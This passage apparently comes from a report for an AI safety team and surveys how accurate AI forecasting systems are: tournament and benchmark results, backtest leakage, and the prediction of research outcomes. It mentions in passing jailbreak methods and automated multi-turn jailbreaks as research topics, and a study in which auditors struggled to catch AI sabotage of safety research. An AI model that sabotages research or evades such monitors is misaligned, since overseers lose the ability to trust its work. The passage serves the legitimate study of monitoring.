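The team needs a new forecast whenever something important happens. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. Alur and colleagues show that the market's probability of a release before the end of the year then jumped to between 95% and 99%. At this stage, the model takes the previous forecast, the reasons for it and the new evidence, and produces a revised forecast with revised reasons.

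Murphy's system keeps a running record of its probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. In the run that reached 28% on the WorldAtlas question, the forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the system found that the president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. It stayed there through several searches, then fell to 28% when the model accounted for the fixed images. Keeping this record improved the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but gave no clear overall improvement with GPT-5.4.

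Bayes' rule is a more formal way to update. The forecaster multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose the team starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and finds three articles, each twice as likely if the answer is yes. If the articles are independent, the odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all three report the same METR result, they are one piece of evidence, and the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%.

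Murphy tried having a language model estimate these ratios. The best version gave each piece of evidence about a third of its full weight, to allow for overlap, and scored 65.7 on the Brier Index. The model scored 70.4 when it revised its probability directly. The test used only 80 questions. Murphy chose the weight using those same questions, which should have favoured the ratio method.

### What Metaculus learned from its tournaments

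Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments for bots, and its 2026 synthesis of 11 analyses compares the ways people build them. It reports many results as *peer scores*, which compare a forecaster with others on the same questions. The evidence includes tournament results and a survey of 39 people who built bots for the autumn 2025 tournament.

| Choice | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This made the biggest difference to scores, and simple bots with leading models reached the top five | First four tournaments |
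| Scaffold | The top five bots beat versions without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question | Autumn 2025 tournament |
| Search service | No single service was consistently better | Three tournaments |
| Number of search services | Bots with more services tended to score higher (correlation 0.42) | Survey correlation |
| Several forecasts | 86% of winners combined them | Survey |
| Recalibration | Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions | Analysis of past forecasts |
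| Model calls per question | Winners averaged about 28 and other entrants 7 | Survey correlation |
| Cost per question | The top 15 spent about $1.40 and the lower half about $0.50 | Survey correlation |

Metaculus estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold helps roughly as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. This may overstate the benefit, because it is based on the five bots that did best, and some of them were probably lucky.

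The survey correlations are even weaker evidence, because people who pay for more searches and model calls may also be more skilled or more careful. Development time had almost no correlation with score, and some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. But a simple mistake could lose many points, and one builder lost 80 on a single question because of a unit error. A system that read 160 minutes as 160 hours would make the same kind of mistake on the METR question.

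Some winners also capped their forecasts, for example between 2% and 98%, and those who did tended to score higher than the other winners. Capping limits the damage from a confident mistake. But a forecaster with a 2% floor would be useless for the very large loss considered earlier, because its forecasts would always be above the 0.2% threshold at which the team should build.

Computing costs are unlikely to be an obstacle. At $1.40 each, running 30 questions every week for a year would cost about $2,200.

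### Cassi's pipeline and a simpler rival

Cassi AI's system follows most of these steps. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information through the search service Tavily, and keeps what is relevant and recent. In the version they describe, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 then made forecasts, and another language model analysed their reasoning to produce the final forecast. Cassi does not recalibrate the result, because it finds that current models are broadly well calibrated.

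When a question comes from a prediction platform, Cassi also compares its forecast with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Alur and colleagues found a similar gain from showing their system the market price. Markets are unlikely to exist for the team's own questions, so it can't rely on this gain.

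In January 2026, Cassi was level on ForecastBench with a much simpler system from xAI. That system gave an early version of Grok 4.20 search and coding tools and averaged eight forecasts. The two systems used different models, so the result doesn't show that Cassi's extra steps were useless. By July, after improving how it gathered and organised information, Cassi had the leading AI system on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

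### Training on settled questions

Developers can train the model itself on questions whose outcomes are already known, instead of changing the software around it. The model receives a question and information from before the outcome, and gives a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to produce forecasts that score well. Zou and colleagues point out that people can't practise this way. Someone estimating the Soviet Union's chance of collapse as of 1980 already knows that it collapsed, while a model trained only on text from before the collapse does not.

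According to Metaculus's synthesis, Lightning Rod's small trained model, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 on a set of Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without this training. Another company, Mantic, trained an open model to about the level of Gemini 3 Pro. But none of the trained models in the synthesis beat the best general models of their time. In Murphy's comparison, Foresight-32B did slightly worse than a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, although the difference could have been due to chance.

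Training also can't replace current information. Wang and colleagues tested two models trained to give calibrated probabilities, without search tools, and both scored about as well as a constant forecast of 50%. Few AI questions have resolved so far, so a safety team might have to train its model mostly on other topics, such as elections and markets. The model might then learn to expect less change than is usual in AI.

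### Old knowledge and private questions

Out-of-date knowledge can be worse than none. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 unresolved prediction-market questions, using a model whose knowledge was more than a year old. The system's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is worse than the score from always answering 50%.

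This is harder for AI questions because the model's searches depend on its training data. A model whose training data ends with GPT-5 may search for GPT-5's time horizon but not GPT-6 Astra's. The team can reduce this risk by including a current list of models, METR's latest results and today's date with every question. It should also keep METR's pages among the sources, since news stories may leave out how METR counted cheating.

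To forecast its review backlog, the team would also need to supply its own project records. Metaculus found no published test of machine forecasters on an organisation's internal questions using internal data. The team could run its own small test by asking the system each month how many projects will be waiting for review four weeks later and comparing the forecasts with the actual numbers.

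## Checking whether a machine forecaster is accurate

The monitoring team can check a forecasting system's accuracy with a backtest or a live test. A backtest uses questions whose answers are already known, so the team gets hundreds of scores the same day. In a live test, the system answers questions that nobody can settle yet, and the team would have to wait until early 2028 to score the one about a 160-hour time horizon. Researchers therefore rely mostly on backtests, but some of the answers can easily leak to the system in a backtest.

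### Leakage in backtests

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a backtest in 2025 includes this question, the answer must be no, because otherwise the question would still be open.

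This problem especially affects questions about AI, because many of them ask whether something will happen before a distant date. For example, a question about whether AI would win Mathematical Olympiad gold before 2030 resolved yes in 2025. Without that result, the question would still be open and nobody could use it in a backtest. A set of resolved questions like this one contains too many yeses, so a system that always expects fast progress will score well on it. Recalibrating a system on the same set would raise its forecasts too much.

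Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset from Halawi and colleagues (2024) had resolved early in this way. In a dataset from Tao and colleagues (2025), at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. That is enough to distort a comparison. If a system's true Brier score is 0.20 and it can infer the answers to a tenth of the questions this way, its score could fall to 0.18. The team can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed.

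Questions that researchers write after the event can also give away the answer. News stories mostly cover what happened, so questions based on them tend to be oddly specific. One question in a dataset from Dai and colleagues (2025) asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are like this, though they call this judgment subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

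News coverage also leaves out failures. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn. Similarly, a set of AI questions written in hindsight would probably include few about abandoned benchmarks or failed research methods. Bosse and colleagues avoided both problems by writing their questions before the outcomes were known.

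Search engines are another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to between January and September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Site owners often update a page without changing its date, and an old article can appear beside new comments or headlines. Leaderboards are a particular risk for AI questions because their maintainers keep adding scores to the same page.

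Search engines rank even old pages using what people have cared about since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A search for AI research from 2023 may similarly favour methods that later succeeded.

Phan and colleagues' forecasting bot used a filter meant to remove articles containing information from after the forecast date. Such a filter misses some of these articles, and it can also make the test too easy. Suppose an article wrongly predicted an outcome, and its publisher corrected it afterwards. A forecaster at the time would have read the wrong prediction, but the filter removes the whole article, so the backtested system never receives it. An archive of pages saved on known dates is safer but takes more work to build.

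The model's training data may also contain the outcome. Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which a model's training data supposedly ends, but they don't design it for testing forecasts. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues prompted it with a cutoff of November 2023, it gave the correct date and place. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting.

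The safest rule is to test a model only on events that happen after its release. But under this rule, a model released last month has only a month of usable questions, and the team would most want to use newer models.

A model trained on settled questions can learn who won an election and use that to infer who won the earlier primaries. Sorting the training questions by date prevents this, but the model is then trained only to forecast events shortly after the ones it has already seen, whereas the monitoring team wants forecasts a year or more ahead.

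Paleka and colleagues do not show that published results would get worse if researchers fixed these problems. Leakage may also leave rankings unchanged if it helps every system equally. Still, the team should use backtests mainly to compare versions of its own system, and not as evidence that a system matches the best human forecasters.

### What can go wrong in a live test

In a live test, the answers cannot leak because the outcomes have not happened yet, but a system can still get credit for other people's work. Many forecasting questions come from public platforms, where people have already posted probabilities and reasons. For example, traders on Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A system that finds the market price can copy it and match the crowd's accuracy.

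Questions on public platforms also lean towards subjects their users enjoy. Polymarket has many about cryptocurrency prices and sport, and Manifold has personal ones, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today. A system's accuracy on these may reveal little about its accuracy on AI. A system can also rank first by luck if it bets heavily on one event that decides many questions.

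The Brier score, on which lower is better, can give too little weight to skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions about events that have an even chance and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly, but knows nothing special about the others, scores 0.125. One who knows nothing special about the rare events, but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. A safety team might well prefer the first forecaster.

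### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench is the main live test that includes superforecasters. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are *market questions* from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, for example whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

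Different forecasters answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's error. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. New systems appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early results are too noisy.

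The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and have not made any for ForecastBench since. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, so the adjustment relies on older models that answered questions in both periods. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, then the best model, 0.101. They expected AI to catch up in November 2026 if the trend continued, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

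In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. It tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value in such a test is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the direction tested, if both are equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, and researchers usually require a value below that before they conclude that two forecasters differ.

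A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy test can give a high p-value even when they differ. The institute was suitably cautious, saying that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. However, Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which depend more on judgment.

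### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, had already criticised the benchmark. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on comments from participants in one of the institute's surveys. The participants pointed out that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, that access to data helps more than judgment on many questions, and that with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually win by chance.

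The last objection is weaker now than when Good Judgment made it. By July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, too many to explain as one lucky entry. But that leaderboard includes only dataset questions, where access to data helps most, and some of the submissions came from the same company. The age of the human forecasts remains a serious problem because it makes the comparison less certain, and it is unclear which side benefits.

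In August, Dominus (2026) made a more detailed criticism in *The Copier Line*, asking how well a forecaster would do by submitting the market price that ForecastBench supplies with each market question. That price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus reported the results on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
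| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the supplied price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price achieves almost four-fifths of Cassi's lead over a constant forecast of 50%. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, a few of which would succeed by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Each result would be significant if tested alone, and Dominus thinks testing these two alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

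Some models clearly copied the prices they were given. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. According to Dominus, Good Judgment cited this correlation in its reply to the July announcement. But GPT-4.5 is not one of the systems behind the claim of parity. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a system that finds the same evidence as the traders may reach the same probability.

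The criticism also applies to people. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to add a little information beyond the market prices, and about the same amount, so the claim of parity still holds. But a high score on market questions does not mainly reflect independent judgment.

The monitoring team's own questions have no market price, so the team needs to know how accurate a forecaster is without one. The baseline models scored only 51.5 without prices, but they had no search tools, and ForecastBench does not show how a full system such as Cassi's would do without the price. The team also shouldn't compare scores from different dates. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the benchmark's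 pool of questions had become harder.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 in which superforecasters and current AI systems would get the same questions. The results do not seem to be public yet.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus already compares people and machines on the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that bots also answered. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that it wouldn't pick bots that were just lucky on these 99. It combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast.

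On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 66%, and it happened, the bots score about −9.5. An average of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative average means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
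|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals won all five, but in 2026 the difference was small enough to be luck. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.3 means about 1% less. The summer 2026 result was closer still, at −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Even so, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

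The interval was narrower in 2026 than in 2025. Both tournaments had more than 90 questions, so it shrank mainly because the two teams' scores differed less on each question. The bots were probably giving much the same probabilities as the professionals.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. In the cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, one of the companies that enter bots, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks AI is close to human performance, though he did not think so a year earlier. First place in a single contest is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because it depends on one entrant's luck as well as skill.

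The newspaper also reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had grown by 6% since June, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Profit is a demanding test because copying the market price earns nothing. But the developer's return is one of the best in Kalshi's history, and many traders who did worse received no coverage.

ForecastBench uses old human forecasts and supplies market prices, while Metaculus has few questions per season. Because these weaknesses differ, it is reassuring that both now show very little difference between the best systems and the best people. On general questions, the monitoring team can reasonably treat a leading AI system as about as accurate as a professional forecaster.

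### What the results say about AI questions

No published comparison of current AI systems with superforecasters or professionals seems to score AI questions separately. AI is one of 17 categories in the spring Metaculus tournament, but Metaculus breaks down the results by question type (yes or no, numeric, or multiple choice). If the 99 questions were spread evenly across the categories, about six would be about AI.

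Even a score for that category might not show whether a system can forecast technical progress. Metaculus's examples include whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March and whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A system could predict these well from legal and financial news and still be unable to predict how fast benchmark scores will rise.

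Results from other subjects suggest that a model's accuracy in one subject does not automatically carry over to another. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model did better on politics than on economics. In the much older Autocast test, science and technology was the hardest category for models but not for people. The closest result for AI comes from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 correctly answered 82% of 964 multiple-choice questions about AI research, about the same share as in biology. However, the model was choosing a study's result from four options, which is quite different from predicting when a capability will arrive.

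Results may be worse on AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" and says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. One surprise proves little, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and people remember the surprises. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a forecasting problem.

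The team's questions are also often conditional, such as how large its backlog will be if a new agent comes out. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real research project.

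### How many questions a test needs

The monitoring team could run its own comparison on AI questions. It would give the same questions to its system and to a few people, and subtract the people's Brier score from the system's on each one. The number of questions it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect, g, and on how much the differences vary between questions, measured by their standard deviation, s:

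number of questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / g)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size g. If s is 0.15 and g is 0.02, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025, the team needs ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)², or about 440 questions.

The 0.15 is only illustrative, and s is smaller if the two forecasters usually agree. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065, probably because the superforecasters had seen the market price and stayed near it. At that value, 83 questions would be enough. Comparing a machine with a group of people would take many more questions if they disagreed about the pace of AI.

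All these figures assume that the questions are independent. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50 / 10.8, or about five. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million of them carry no more information than five. To reach 440, the team would need about 95 separate sets of 50 questions, each independent of the others. If a year of AI progress provides one such set, the team would have its answer in the next century.

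Forecasting questions about AI are correlated because one new model or training method can raise many scores at once. People's benchmark forecasts tended to be wrong together for the same reason. A delayed release or a change to METR's task suite can also affect several questions.

These shared causes matter if they favour one forecaster over the other. Suppose the machine gives ten capabilities a 60% chance each and the people give them 40%. If progress is fast and eight of the ten arrive, the machine's Brier score is 0.20 and the people's is 0.32. If progress is slow and only two arrive, the scores are reversed. Either way, the team has mostly learned whether progress was fast that year, even though it has ten results. If both forecasters had given the same probabilities, the differences between their scores would all be zero.

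The team can reduce the correlation by choosing questions whose outcomes have different causes and spreading them over several years. For backtests, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend using separate periods and varying the date from which the system forecasts, so that one big event, such as an election, does not affect every period.

A small test can still reveal a large error. The team's earlier example was a useless forecaster that says 60% or 10% at random, so that 30% of the events it rates at 10% happen. Suppose the team waits for 20 independent events that its own system rated at 10%, and stops trusting the system if five or more happen. A calibrated system would fail this test about 4% of the time, while the useless one would fail about 76% of the time. The 20 events should come from as many different subjects as possible, such as the team's own backlog, a competitor's release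 date, a safety benchmark and a pending regulation.

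## Predicting the results and impact of research

Suppose the monitoring team decides to build its monitor. It has eight ideas for how the monitor could work but time to develop only one. The team wants to know which idea will catch the most sabotage in a test, whether other researchers are about to publish the same method, and how much a better monitor would reduce the risk of a disaster.

Machine forecasters have their best record on experimental results, where researchers have scored thousands of their predictions about which of two ideas will do better. Attempts to predict what a field will study next are newer, and they use another language model to check which predictions came true. Nobody seems to have published scored forecasts of the impact of safety research.

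### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training). A forecaster reads descriptions of both ideas, without the results, and predicts which one will win on more of the paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair has at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1.

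The system searches for related papers from before that date, summarises them, and passes the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 6,000 pairs. Summarising whole papers helped much more than using abstracts, which leave out details such as how a method performed against particular competing methods.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a particular benchmark. They trained it on most of the 11,488 pairs they took from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked published methods by their scores.

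| Test pairs | Number | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI ideas | 1,585 | GPT-4.1 with search: 77.0% | Same model and search, no extra training: 51.9% |
| Published language-model ideas, also given to experts | 45 | GPT-4.1 with search: 64.4% | Majority of five experts: 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas for prompting models | 33 | GPT-4.1 with search: 63.6% | None |
| Ideas on language benchmarks | 869 | Qwen3-8B: 77.1% | GPT-5: 61.1% |
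| Ideas on other benchmarks, such as speech synthesis | 705 | Qwen3-8B: 45.7% | GPT-5: 46.0% |

Both groups showed the models every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if the model changed its pick. Under this rule, a model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and kept its choice would score 50%. The 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without extra training may therefore reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing.

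The 25 experts, five for each of five topics, spent about nine minutes on each pair. They answered each pair once, so guessing would have given them 50%. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64%) and the experts' majority got 22 (49%), a difference small enough that luck could explain much of it. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, the experts' accuracy rose to 60%.

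The unpublished ideas are the closest to the team's situation. Each pair compared a new prompting method with a baseline, and the ideas had never appeared online, so the system could not have seen the answers. It got 21 of 33 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Random guessing may also be too weak a comparison, because if the baseline won 60% of the pairs, always picking the baseline would score 60%.

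Published pairs may be easier to predict because authors seldom publish a method that loses to its baselines, so a system could do well by recognising which idea the paper proposes. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found about the same accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas did not mislead the system either. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts. Of the 289 they could test, 34 noticeably lowered accuracy when they pointed to the wrong idea, and the researchers say they cannot rule out others.

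Mule and colleagues' 77.1% is weaker evidence of how well a model would judge future ideas. Their training and test sets contain ideas from the same years, so the model learned from ideas as recent as the ones it had to judge. Entries on a leaderboard also come from different years, and later methods usually score higher, so a model can often pick the better idea by guessing which is newer. One of their models justified its picks by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Guessing which idea is newer wouldn't help a team whose eight ideas are all new.

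The model did much worse on benchmarks outside language processing, where the papers dated from 2024 or later. Part of the drop may come from near-ties, which Mule and colleagues left out of the main test. Even in the main test, accuracy was 71% when the two scores were about one standard deviation apart and about 85% when the gap was larger. On a version of Wen and colleagues' test set, the best of their models scored 67%.

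### What modest accuracy buys

A forecaster that is right about 65% of pairs can still save the team a lot of work. Suppose it compares the team's eight ideas in a knockout tournament. The best idea has to win three rounds. If each choice is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that it wins is

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.27

A random pick would be the best idea 12.5% of the time. The winner is one of the two best ideas 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With 77% accuracy, the best idea would win 46% of the time.

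The team could also stop the tournament before the final and test both finalists. The best idea has a 42% chance (0.65 × 0.65) of reaching the final, and a reliable experiment would then identify it. The unpublished prompting ideas took researchers an average of 103 hours each to implement and test. At that rate, testing all eight ideas would take one person about five months, while testing two would take about five weeks.

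The forecaster's errors are probably not independent. If it misjudges the best idea in one round, it may misjudge it in the next. In the extreme case, it picks the best idea either in every round or in none, and the idea wins the tournament 65% of the time. In the other 35%, rerunning the tournament would not help.

Accuracy also depends on which ideas are being compared. In a tournament, strong ideas tend to meet in the final, where the difference between them is small and the forecaster is more likely to pick the wrong one. This mistake matters less, because both ideas are good.

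In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used knockout tournaments to choose which solutions an AI agent would run. The agent worked on 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics chip for each. At every step, it wrote 15 candidate solutions, a language model compared them in pairs, and the agent ran only the winner. The researchers used comparisons because they had found language models unreliable at predicting exact scores.

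The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result, and to 0.729 when the forecaster could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Both versions reached the original agent's final score after about 15 hours.

In this test, the quality of the candidates limited the agent more than the choice between them, and even near-perfect choices would not have helped much more. When Foster and colleagues ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the best, without counting the extra computing time, the agent scored 0.748. The forecaster with pilot experiments therefore achieved about 70% of the available improvement, and the one without them about 42%.

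Newer models need less special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five current models a machine learning program's code and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the resulting score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 changes.

They also measured R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a forecaster ranks first achieves on average

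√R²

of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its first choice should achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38, which gives 62%.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would choose among serious proposals. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, and telling a harmful change from a helpful one is easier than ranking eight ideas that all seem helpful. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, and the team would not know in advance which task its own problem resembles.

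### Learning from past experiments

A forecaster can do better if it knows how similar experiments turned out. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues collected records of 2,653 experiments, which covered nine settings and took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each record describes a starting program, a change to it and the effect on its score. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of a proposed change, with or without showing it records of other experiments in the same setting.

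The table shows how well the predicted order of the changes matched the actual order. A value of 1 means the orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The nearest-neighbour method is a simple statistical baseline that predicts the median result of the most similar past experiments.

| Setting | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a small language model | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
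| Pre-training a diffusion language model | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Further training on coding | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Without records, Opus 5 did worse than the simple method in four of the five settings, but with them it did better in all five, even in the coding setting, where it had only 34. In the first setting, Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them. A safety team may therefore gain more from keeping good notes on its experiments, including the failures, than from paying for a better model.

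Records from one setting also helped in others. When Opus 5 had to choose 3 of 16 changes to run, records from other pre-training settings cut by 52% the average gain it lost by missing the best change, though one of the five settings saw no improvement.

The nearest-neighbour method did badly at this because the same change can have opposite effects in different programs. In one example, switching to a variant of the Muon optimiser had mostly helped elsewhere, so the method predicted an improvement. But the new program already used Muon, and the change made the program worse. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records.

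Predicting the effects of 16 changes cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for running a typical experiment. But the method relies on records that would cost about $516,000 to produce at the same price for computing time, so it is cheap mainly for a team that already has such records from earlier work.

All these experiments measured things like prediction error, test scores and speed, so the results are more directly useful for making AI more capable than for making it safe. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that both researchers and AI models were poor at predicting the results of six AI safety experiments.

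Results from the natural sciences are also discouraging. According to *SciPredict* (2026), leading models without web search correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental outcomes, compared with about 20% for experts in the relevant fields. Even the models that beat the experts were wrong most of the time, so their small advantage is not very useful. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

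### What researchers will study next

Before starting work, the monitoring team might ask whether someone else will soon publish a monitor it could use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested a broader version of this question. They gave language models the machine learning papers published on a topic up to a certain date and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. They ran 624 tests, covering 52 topics at 12 monthly dates each.

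To score an idea, they searched for the ten most similar papers from the following four months. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged how closely each paper matched the idea's problem, method and details. These judgments can be difficult. In an earlier version of the test, one forecast was that researchers would automate jailbreaks that use planned tactics over several messages. The judge accepted a paper whose system chose from seven known attacks, but rejected one whose system discovered its own strategies.

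When GPT-4.1 read up to 20 recent abstracts, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 49% of the tests. That share rose to 76% when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers, although only 30% of its individual ideas matched. With the same kind of summary, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, had at least one match in 95% of the tests, and 55% of its individual ideas matched.

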